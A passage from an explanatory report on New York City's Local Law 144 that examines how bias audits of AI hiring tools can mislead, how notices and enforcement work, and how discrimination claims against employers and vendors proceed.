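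1 − 0.96¹⁸ = 0.52

The two studies are therefore compatible.

### Test data that reveal little about the tool

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16 percent used test data. For the other 9 percent, the researchers couldn't tell.

Some of the test data had no connection to the tool's behaviour. Gerchick and colleagues describe a 2024 audit for the vendor Landed that used a random number generator to produce the candidates' scores. Random scores are the same across groups on average, so with 1,000 people in each of two groups, the impact ratio would be above 0.9 about 98 percent of the time, however biased the real tool was. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

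It can be hard to tell what an audit measured, as a more recent example shows. The accounting firm PwC (2026) posted an audit without identifying the tool or the auditor. PwC had not yet deployed the tool, so the auditor used 95,715 records of earlier applications, each marked to show whether it had passed. PwC calls these data "historic", but under the city's definition they are test data, because they did not come from using the tool on candidates.

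PwC does not explain who or what decided whether an application passed. If the auditor ran the new tool on old applications, the results are useful. If the records show decisions that recruiters or older software had already made, the audit measured the old process and reveals nothing about the new tool. (PwC also reserves the right to argue that the law doesn't cover its use of the tool.)

### Candidates whose sex or race is unknown

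In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some candidates and left them out of the ratios. Several audits left out far more people than they included.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest ratios that the missing people could produce. Suppose a group has n known members, of whom s advanced, and x candidates are of unknown group. If all x belong to the group, its selection rate must lie between two limits:

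s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown candidates, and the upper limit assumes that it advanced them all. Dividing each limit by the comparison group's rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

Take a group with 100 known members, of whom 45 advanced, a comparison rate of 0.50 and 50 candidates of unknown group:

- reported ratio = (45 / 100) / 0.50 = 0.90
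- lowest possible ratio = (45 / 150) / 0.50 = 0.60
- highest possible ratio = (95 / 150) / 0.50 = 1.27

At the top of the range, this group would have the highest rate, 0.633, and become the benchmark. The comparison group's ratio would then be 0.50 / 0.633 = 0.79. The reported 0.90 is therefore consistent with a disadvantage for either group.

In the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70 percent of the lowest possible ratios were below 0.8. But the calculation assigns all of an audit's missing people to each group in turn, for example first to Black candidates and then to Asian candidates, so the lowest ratios for different groups cannot all be correct at once.

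The researchers also tried assigning missing people to groups in the same proportions as the known candidates. If the group in the example makes up 20 percent of the known candidates, it gets 10 of the 50 missing people, and its ratio lies between 0.82 and 1.00. Under this assumption, 28 percent of the lowest possible ratios were below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues consider both assumptions unlikely. The proportional assumption is probably more accurate for most groups, although people who decline to give their race may differ from those who do. Even the 28 percent figure is a warning rather than an estimate of how many tools break the four-fifths rule, because it still assumes the tool rejected every missing member of the group. It also includes ratios that were already below 0.8.

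An auditor can easily narrow the range, because the employer knows whether each unknown candidate advanced. If 25 of the 50 advanced, the ratio is lowest when all 25 rejected candidates belong to the group and none of those who advanced do, which gives (45 / 125) / 0.50 = 0.72. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives (70 / 125) / 0.50 = 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues want audits to include selection rates for people of unknown sex or race, which the city doesn't require.

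Readers can sometimes work this out for themselves. In PwC's audit, 29,312 of 41,715 Asian applicants passed. Their impact ratio was 0.81, the lowest in the table. PwC mentions that some applicants were of unknown sex or race but not how many, although the city requires the number. Its comparison by sex covers 87,026 people and its comparison by race 83,358, so at least 3,668 people of unknown race are missing from the second. If they were all Asian and all failed, the ratio would be

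[29,312 / (41,715 + 3,668)] / 0.862 = 0.75

That is too pessimistic, because the comparison by sex includes 2,989 more successful applicants than the comparison by race. Most of the missing people must therefore have passed, and only about 700 failed. Even if all 700 were Asian, the ratio would be about 0.80. Applicants who gave neither their sex nor their race could lower the ratio further.

PwC's table also has no row for women of two or more races. There were at most 1,435 of them, less than 2 percent of the data, so the auditor could leave out their impact ratio. But the city still requires their number and selection rate.

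### The same results under different employers' names

Pfizer posted DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023). It covers ten HireVue assessments, including communication, agreeableness and a set of games, for internships and graduate jobs. In the first table, on adaptability, 68 percent of 7,161 men and 65 percent of 3,884 women scored above the bottom tier, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.95.

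The clothing retailer Burlington posted the same results in its own 2023 report. Gerchick and colleagues call such repeats "silent duplicates" and think reports from Pfizer, Burlington, JetBlue and Citizens share some underlying analyses. All the duplicates they found were in audits by DCI, and all but one of those audits described HireVue tools.

The likely reason is that the audit used pooled data, which the city allows. According to the Pfizer report, the data came from several employers' applicants across the country in 2021 and 2022. The report identifies the cut-off Pfizer uses, between the bottom and middle tiers, but gives no results for Pfizer's own applicants, so a candidate can't find out how Pfizer's interviews treated people like her.

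HireVue (2023) presented DCI's audit as "foundational research" that could support customers' use of its algorithms. Pooled results can serve that purpose, but they can't replace a check of each employer's own hiring.

Customers of other vendors also share audits. The trading firm Jump Trading has BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025) on its website. The audit covers a model from the vendor Eightfold that matches candidates to jobs. Another company's site has a BABL AI summary with the same date and wording.

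### Why some HireVue ratios are above 1

Under the city's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these audits were DCI's, of HireVue tools.

DCI analyses each employer's use of a tool separately and then averages the results. To make the average meaningful, it compares every group with the same benchmark group for all employers. It chooses a benchmark group that has a high selection rate and enough members across the employers' data, which may not be the group with the highest rate overall.

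For example, in Pfizer's results for agreeableness, DCI used Black women as the benchmark, although Asian women had a much higher rate. The last column below divides each group's rate by Asian women's rate instead.

| Group | Candidates | Share above the bottom tier | Published ratio | Ratio to Asian women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 307 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 219 | 0.71 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
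| White women | 569 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Black women | 190 | 0.62 | Benchmark | 0.82 |
| Black men | 137 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Women of two or more races | 52 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

None of the published ratios in this comparison is below 0.8, but two groups fall below 0.8 when the highest group is the benchmark. The last column is only a rough check, because DCI warns that readers cannot calculate its average ratios from its average selection rates.

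One audit outside this group had ratios above 1 for a simpler reason, which is that it compared each group's rate with the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2 percent of the data. This also departs from the city's formula, but it prevents a handful of people from setting the standard for everyone else.

### What an average can hide

DCI averages the ratios by multiplying them and taking a root:

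average ratio = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)^(1/k)

Here k is the number of separate uses of the tool. The geometric mean is a sensible way to average ratios because 0.5 and 2 average to 1, but it can hide differences between employers. If Black candidates have a ratio of 0.60 at one employer and 1.50 at another, the average is √(0.60 × 1.50) ≈ 0.95, and a reader can't see either employer's result.

DCI also leaves a group out of an employer's results unless at least three of its members are above the cut-off and at least three are below it. If 20 Black men apply to one employer and none gets past the bottom tier, that result does not enter the average for Black men. Some limit of this kind makes technical sense, because a single ratio of zero would make the whole average zero. But the rule removes some of the worst outcomes, and the Pfizer report doesn't show how often this happened.

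DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024), a later report that Burlington posted, pools applicants from 2022 to 2024 and contains a clue to how much employers differ. Half of the 16 men of two or more races scored above the bottom tier, compared with 79 percent of white women, the benchmark group. Dividing 0.50 by 0.79 gives 0.63, but the published ratio is 1.67.

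Both figures can be correct because they cover different employers. If all 16 men came from a single employer's use of the tool, white women's rate there must have been

0.50 / 1.67 = 0.30

That is far below their average of 0.79, so at least one employer's results looked nothing like the pooled ones.

The 2024 report also gives results for two cut-offs. Asian men avoided the bottom tier slightly more often than white women (80 versus 79 percent, a ratio of 1.07). But only 38 percent of Asian men reached the top tier, compared with 53 percent of white women (a ratio of 0.74). The second result is more relevant to an employer that advances only the top tier. DCI warns that its cut-offs may not match the ones an employer uses.

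Research on pymetrics, the vendor of game-based tests, shows how much adverse impact can be hidden by pooling results across positions. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data. They counted a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. About 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to the positions with adverse impact.

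Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to report results by position and note that the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62 percent of the audits in the earlier collection.

DCI already calculates separate results for each employer before it averages them, so an employer in the pool should ask for its own. Those results may be less precise, but they describe the employer's own candidates.

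### What it means when a tool "passes"

The city sets no pass mark, but some companies announce that a tool has passed. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit, based entirely on test data, that marked every result green for "clear". Another vendor claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

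BABL AI reported that Eightfold's tool had passed various criteria, even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool. That could mean its standards are easy to meet, but companies may also fix problems first or decide not to use a tool that fails.

A company can pass BABL AI's audit by testing properly and publishing accurate results, even if those results show a large gap between groups. In its 2026 audit of Eightfold's AI Interviewer, BABL AI aimed to determine whether the company's testing methods met the audit criteria and whether its statements were free from serious errors (BABL AI, 2026, opening letter).

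On Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026) page, the auditor cautions that the audit does not certify the model as free of bias and that "No audit can make that claim." An employer that tells candidates its interview software "passed a bias audit" should include that caveat, or replace the claim with the lowest impact ratio and the number of people used to calculate it.

### Questions to ask about any audit

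- Did the tool itself produce the scores or decisions in the data?
- How many of the candidates applied to this employer, and for which jobs?
- When did they apply? Some 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audit.
- Does the cut-off in the audit match the one the employer uses?
- Does the benchmark group have the highest rate? If not, what happens to the ratios when the highest group replaces it?
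- How many candidates were of unknown sex or race, and how many of them advanced?
- Which groups have no ratio, and how many people were in them?
- If the tool "passed", what result would have made it fail?

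## Publishing results, notifying candidates and enforcement in New York City

Candidates can ask these questions only if they can find the audit, so Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates who live in the city before using software to assess them. Ignoring these duties could in theory cost an employer hundreds of thousands of dollars, but as of early December 2026, no fine or lawsuit under the law appears to be public.

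### What employers must post

Under DCWP's rule, an employer must post the following in a clear and conspicuous way on the employment section of its website before it uses the tool:

- the date of the most recent bias audit
- the source of the data, with an explanation
- the number of people of unknown sex or race whom the tool assessed
- each group's number of applicants, selection or scoring rate, and impact ratio
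- the "distribution date", which is the day the employer began using the tool

An employer can publish the summary by linking to another website if the link's label identifies it as a link to bias audit results. A link marked "Legal" would not comply. The employer must keep the summary up for at least six months after last using the tool for an employment decision.

These duties cover only the latest audit, so an employer can delete last year's results when it posts this year's. Employers don't have to send anything to the city.

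### What candidates must be told

The notice duties have different deadlines:

| Information | Deadline |
|---|---|
| That the employer will use an AEDT to assess the candidate | 10 business days before use |
| Which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess | 10 business days before use |
| How to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation | 10 business days before use, in the same notice |
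| The type of data collected, its source and how long the employer keeps it | On the website, or within 30 days of a written request |

An employer can give the notice on its careers site, in the job advertisement, or by mail or email. If a company emails a candidate on Monday, December 7, 2026, it must wait ten business days, until Monday, December 21, before using the tool on her. But DCWP also accepts a general notice on the careers site that doesn't mention a specific job, and counts the ten days from when that notice was posted. A company that posted one last year can score a candidate's interview on the day she applies, even if she never saw the notice.

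The law doesn't specify whether "use" begins when the candidate records her answers or when the software scores them. An employer that sends notices by email could arguably let her record immediately and wait ten business days to run the software. That would be little help to a candidate who stammers and wants a different kind of interview, so the notice should arrive before she records anything.

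The rule on data is also badly drafted. The New York City Council let employers choose between publishing the information and supplying it on request. DCWP's rule joins the two options with "and". It then requires employers to explain why disclosure would break the law, which makes sense only if they refuse to disclose. The safest course is to post the information along with instructions for written requests.

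### Requests for an alternative

The Council required the notice to "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation", but DCWP's rule says employers don't have to provide an alternative process. So if a candidate asks for a human to rate her interview, the employer can refuse without giving a reason. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) refers to a right to "opt out", which overstates what the city guarantees.

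One could argue that the Council would not have created a request that employers may always refuse. But it set no duty to grant the request, no criteria for deciding and no deadline for a reply, so DCWP's interpretation fits the text. Candidates will get a stronger right only if the Council amends the law. (Disabled candidates are in a better position, because other laws can require an accommodation.)

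### A sample notice

Take the Manhattan bank that rejects everyone who scores below 36 on a recorded interview. It could email applicants this notice with their invitation:

> This notice is for applicants who live in New York City. We use an automated employment decision tool to score recorded interviews for customer service jobs. We will not use it to assess you until at least 10 business days after we send this notice. The tool transcribes your answers and scores the words to assess communication, problem solving and willingness to learn. It does not analyse your face or tone of voice. We collect the video you record and the transcript and scores our vendor's software produces, and we keep them all for two years. The vendor trained the software on earlier interviews that people had rated. You can request a different selection process, or an accommodation for a disability, by replying to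 this email before you record your answers. We will consider every request but may not be able to offer everyone a different process. An independent auditor completed the latest bias audit of this tool on September 14, 2026. The results are on our careers page under "Bias audit results".

The sentence about training is a precaution, because the law covers data "collected for" the tool, which could include the vendor's training data as well as the candidate's recording.

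Some notice templates are less specific. In one from the vendor WeCreateProblems, the employer fills in the tool's functions, with "plagiarism detection" and "image analysis" as suggested entries. The law requires the notice to list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, so an employer would have to add them.

Even from the bank's fuller notice, a candidate can't learn:

- that a score below 36 means rejection
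- whether the software transcribed her answers correctly
- whether people with high scores do the job better
- whether applicants who ask for a different process wait longer or do worse
- which company's product scored her

The law doesn't require the bank to disclose any of this, or to tell her after a rejection that the score was the reason. Without the product name, she could also find it harder to complain, because DCWP asks for the tool's name and type. A candidate who suspects a violation should keep the interview invitation, which may identify the vendor, and a dated copy of the careers page.

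### How much a violation can cost

The Council set a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day. Each later violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500. Each day an employer uses a tool without a current audit and a published summary is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give a candidate a required notice. The law firm Fisher Phillips counts three notice obligations and notes that total penalties have no cap.

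Suppose an employer scores 10 city residents a day for 20 days, with no audit and no notice. For using the tool without an audit, the maximum penalty is

$500 + 19 × $1,500 = $29,000

For the notices, suppose DCWP counts two missing items for each candidate: that the employer uses a tool, and what the tool assesses. That makes 400 violations, 20 of them on the first day:

20 × $500 + 380 × $1,500 = $580,000

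The total is $609,000, and 95 percent of it comes from the missing notices. The employer could have avoided that part by posting one web page ten business days before it started using the tool.

The actual penalty could be far lower. The *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York sets penalties of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. If the employer doesn't answer the charge, the first two amounts rise to $500 and $1,500. If DCWP charged only one day of use and one missing notice, the employer would owe $750.

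The schedule appears to count a violation as a repeat only if the employer has admitted, settled or lost a case over the same provision within the previous two years. An employer facing its first case could therefore argue that all 400 notice violations were first violations. But the law sets a minimum of $500 for violations after the first day, so even then the notices would cost

20 × $375 + 380 × $500 = $197,500

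The employer might also argue that it omitted one notice rather than 400. That is difficult to argue because the law penalises the failure to provide a notice "to a candidate".

DCWP brings these cases before the city's administrative tribunal, and the city's lawyers can ask a court to order compliance. Candidates keep any existing right to sue, but the law doesn't provide them with damages.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

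In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched online for the required documents as job seekers would. Wright and colleagues trained the students and checked their findings for *Null Compliance* (2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The employers came mainly from a list of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

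| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. Students who found no notice had clicked through an average of 17 pages, and those who found no audit had clicked through 19. Some employers put the documents in a website footer or FAQ, among diversity reports and privacy policies. Most real applicants would probably give up sooner than these students, who had an hour's training and were earning course credit.

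The other 95 percent of employers did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The table shows how the city's rules apply to each.

| Possible reason | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use an AEDT | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its software | Only if it is wrong |
| It sends its notices by mail or email | No, but it must still post an audit summary |
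| It posted the documents where the students did not find them | Yes, if they were not clear and conspicuous |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if it uses an AEDT |
| It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a compliance rate, because they don't know how many the law covers. Of the 267 employers with open city jobs, 14 posted an audit. If the law covered only 20 employers, including those 14, then 70 percent had published one, but if it covered 200, the share was 7 percent.

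The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had complied by no longer using such tools for jobs in New York City, so the law had changed its behaviour without producing a document for the students to find.

Some employers also appear to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits (about 2 percent) were below 0.8, although the paper elsewhere implies 4 percent. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8.

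An employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing the audit results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate build a discrimination case, whereas the penalty for using a tool without publishing is at most $1,500 a day, and only if DCWP acts. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500). That figure excludes penalties for failing to notify candidates, which exceed it after 20 days in the example above. But an employer can avoid those penalties by posting a notice and withholding only the audit.

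Wright and colleagues want employers to submit audits in a standard format to a common repository. Applicants would no longer have to search for the audits, but the repository would not reveal which employers are breaking the law unless those that consider themselves exempt also had to file. The researchers therefore also propose that the law cover any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however the employer uses it.

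### The state comptroller's audit of DCWP

Students can't demand an employer's internal records, so they depend on DCWP to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, which audits HireVue's tools and stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement. The comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read DCWP's procedures, tested the complaint system and checked the agency's reviews of published audits.

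To test the complaint system, the auditors called 311, the city's information line, and tried to report an employer. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer instead. Staff did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, and the online instructions did not explain how to file one.

A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that three of 12 test calls reached the right place and that DCWP received only two complaints in two years. The sample is small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of misdirected calls is roughly 43 to 95 percent. Even 43 percent would be a serious failure for an agency that relies on complaints to find violations.

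DCWP also reviewed 32 companies whose bias audits the Cornell researchers and the ACLU had collected, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office, although it could have.

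No tribunal has confirmed these 17 potential violations. One company may account for several of them, so they don't show that half of the companies broke the law. Still, the gap between one and 17 suggests that DCWP mostly checked whether documents existed rather than whether they met the requirements. The review also left out employers that had published nothing, where the worst violations are likely to be.

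The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. In June 2025 Mayuga, then its commissioner, had similarly told the Council that DCWP had not received many complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". The point about resources is fair, but the low number of complaints is weak evidence that violations are rare. Candidates can seldom tell whether an employer's software falls under the law, and a complaint made through 311 would probably not have reached the right place.

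The comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it agreed to:

- clarify how to file a complaint, train staff across divisions and track each complaint to its outcome
- consult the technology office and review published audits more thoroughly
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year
- interview employers, watch demonstrations of their tools and examine system documents where appropriate

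DCWP would not commit to researching why it receives so few complaints, setting up a process to find violations without them, or fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found. This weakens the rest of the plan, because better investigations do little good if the agency seldom opens one. Wright and colleagues had believed that DCWP could not investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the law allows it to.

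### Enforcement under Samuel Levine

DCWP gave that response before its leadership changed. In January 2026 Samuel Levine became commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he worked on discrimination by AI, among other issues, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In his first weeks, DCWP sued a delivery company and its chief executive personally. It also announced a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees.

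The agency also has more money. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the Council in May that DCWP employed 409 people and was authorized to employ 561, its highest number ever. He listed more than a dozen enforcement targets, including delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a used car dealer, but none of the cases concerned hiring software.

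The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable*, published on September 15, 2026, cites Local Law 144 as the first law of its kind in the country and urges the city to regulate AI proactively. The Public Advocate is an elected watchdog who can't fine employers or change DCWP's rules.

The Council's October 5 hearing on the risks of AI lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Levine, one of the speakers, had given a speech the week before setting out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Enforcing Local Law 144 would fit that strategy, but no public case against an employer appears to have followed.

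Some lawyers and vendors expect more enforcement. In November WilmerHale listed algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. It also noted that DCWP has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* predicts more investigations and "real penalties". These forecasts come from companies that sell legal or technical help, and the public record doesn't yet support them. In August DCWP was still announcing on its page about the law that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023.

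DCWP took some enforcement action before mid-2025, but Timko and Schmidt describe it as rare and poorly documented, with no follow-up to check that employers fixed the problems. Without a published decision, it is unclear how many violations the agency would count for 200 missing notices, or how prominent a link has to be.

An employer that uses these tools should not assume that limited enforcement makes it safe to ignore the law. Levine can issue subpoenas, and DCWP's first contact may be a request for information. The employer would then need to show what its careers page contained on a particular day, when it sent each notice, and how recruiters used the scores. It can't easily reconstruct that evidence later, so it should keep dated records from the start.

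## Discrimination claims that a bias audit does not prevent

Local Law 144 does not provide damages for candidates, but they can sue under older discrimination laws. A current bias audit is not a defence to those claims. The audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity, while the most prominent disputes over hiring software also involve age and disability. The federal government has stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, so it is now up to candidates, states and cities to bring them.

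### How a disparate-impact claim proceeds

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the prohibition includes disparate impact. The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, although neither was significantly related to doing the job.

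Congress changed the rules of proof in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that advises federal agencies on the law, describes three steps:

1. The candidate shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
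3. If the employer succeeds, the candidate can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose a retailer advances everyone who scores at least 60 on a video interview. Of 1,000 white applicants, 500 advance, and of 400 Black applicants, 140 do:

impact ratio = (140 / 400) / (500 / 1,000) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

The gap is 5.1 standard deviations, well above the two or three that courts often look for. With a twentieth as many applicants, it would be only 1.1 standard deviations, and the retailer could plausibly blame chance.

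A rejected Black candidate must also show that the score caused the gap. If recruiters read résumés before making their choice, either stage could have caused the gap, so she would need the pass rates for each. However, Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated. The retailer can't defend the score by pointing out that it later hired enough Black applicants to balance the total. The Supreme Court rejected that "bottom line" defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which concerned a written test that state employees had to pass to be considered for promotion.

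At the second step, the retailer needs evidence that the interview relates to the job. Federal guidelines from 1978 accept proof that scores correlate with work performance, that the test's content represents the work, or that the test measures a characteristic the job requires. Showing that the software's scores match those of human raters is not enough by itself, because the raters may have rewarded something irrelevant. An interview that asks applicants to respond to an angry customer would be easier to defend for a service desk job than for a stockroom job.

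Booth and colleagues' analysis of mock interviews illustrates the kind of evidence that could be used at the third step. Their words-only model was almost as accurate as the one that added voice and face, and had a better impact ratio for men and women. If the retailer's vendor offered both versions and the retailer insisted on the one with voice and face, a woman with similar figures for that job would have a good argument. She could also propose a different cut-off or a human rating, but would have to show that it worked equally well.

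A candidate who wins a discrimination claim can receive back pay or a court order that changes the practice. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

### How a published audit can help either side

An impact ratio of 0.70 on the retailer's careers page would give the candidate evidence for the first step before she had access to any internal records. It would also make it hard for the retailer to deny knowing about the gap, which could matter at the third step if the retailer published similar figures every year and never asked the vendor for an alternative. But the audit alone wouldn't prove disparate treatment, because an employer can know about a disparity without intending it.

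A published ratio of 0.95 helps the retailer if the audit covers the same job, applicants and cut-off. Results pooled from several employers are weak evidence for either side, because the other side can object that the ratio came from other employers' applicants.

Employers can keep some of their other testing secret. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about application-screening software, ruled that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but the judge held that this did not waive its right to confidentiality.

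An employer could publish the ratios New York City requires while its lawyers privately commission more revealing tests, such as a ratio at the actual cut-off. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend putting lawyers in charge of bias testing to keep the results confidential. Confidentiality may encourage companies to test more honestly, but candidates may then see only the least informative results. An employer that used a private test as evidence in court would probably have to disclose it.

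The Workday plaintiffs also failed to get applicant data from Workday, because the company had no legal right to demand that data from its customers. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. For a candidate in this position, a published audit may contain the only figures available at the start of a case.

### What disability law requires

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects individuals, so a disabled candidate can win a claim without group statistics. An employer must provide reasonable accommodation for a known disability unless it would cause undue hardship, which means significant difficulty or expense. A deaf candidate might need captions written by a person, and someone who stammers might need more time or a human rater. The employer can choose which accommodation to provide, as long as it works.

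The ADA also prohibits tests that screen out a disabled person, or tend to, unless they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Suppose a warehouse requires a score of 60 on its video interview, and an applicant who stammers gets 52. An expert then shortens the pauses in his recording and scores the same answers again, and his score rises to 63. This is strong evidence that the tool screened him out because of his stammer, even if everyone else who stammers passed. An employer hiring telephone agents would have a better case for testing clear speech, but it would still have to consider an accommodation.

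Another ADA rule, especially relevant to video interviews, covers tests given to people whose disability affects their hearing, sight, hand movements or speech. The employer must choose and give these tests in a way that measures the intended skill rather than the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired skill. A problem-solving score calculated from a garbled transcript of slurred speech would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

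Before making a job offer, an employer may not require a medical examination or ask whether a candidate has a disability, but it may ask whether she can do specific tasks. "Describe a difficult day at work" is an ordinary question even if she mentions an illness in her answer, while "Have you ever taken leave for stress?" probably breaks the rule.

The way an interview is scored can make it a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), an employer gave staff seeking promotion the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that psychologists also use to diagnose mental illness. The employer said it was interested only in personality traits, but a federal appeals court held that the test was a medical examination because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness. On this reasoning, using software to look for signs of depression in a candidate's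 voice would be unlawful before a job offer, whatever the vendor called the score. Scoring everyday talkativeness would not be a medical examination, but it could still screen out a disabled person.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, the ACLU and other lawyers filed a complaint against HireVue and Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). They filed it on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who had worked for Intuit in seasonal roles for several years and had received good reviews and bonuses.

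In spring 2024, D.K. applied for promotion to seasonal manager, which required a HireVue video interview. According to the ACLU, she asked for captions by a human captioner, and Intuit refused. It then turned her down, and she received feedback to "practice active listening".

The ACLU argues that the companies violated the ADA, Title VII and Colorado's anti-discrimination law. It objects to both the missing captions and the automated scoring of her speech. It argues that speech recognition makes more errors for deaf speakers, and for Indigenous speakers whose accent or dialect differs from standard American English, so the software could lower her score for both reasons.

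Both companies called the complaint meritless. Intuit replied that it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said the ACLU had misunderstood the technology, because Intuit had not used HireVue's AI scoring in this interview.

If Friedman is right that nobody calculated a score, transcription errors could not have lowered it, and the claims about biased scoring lose most of their basis. The accommodation claim would survive, because a deaf candidate can need captions whether software or a person evaluates her answers. Intuit would have to show that it offered an effective alternative or that human captioning would have caused undue hardship. The feedback about listening also raises the question of whether a human evaluator treated the effects of her deafness as a lack of skill.

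Neither agency appears to have announced a decision. This is weak evidence about the strength of the case, because federal law bars the EEOC from making such complaints public.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the liability of vendors

The leading case on whether candidates can sue a vendor is about screening written applications, not video interviews. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform. Employers rejected him every time, often within minutes, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). He sued Workday in a federal court in California in February 2023.

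Mobley first argued that Workday was an "employment agency". Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version but let him try again. In July 2024 she accepted a different argument, that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers that used its software. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that it was plausible those employers had delegated to Workday the work of rejecting and advancing candidates.

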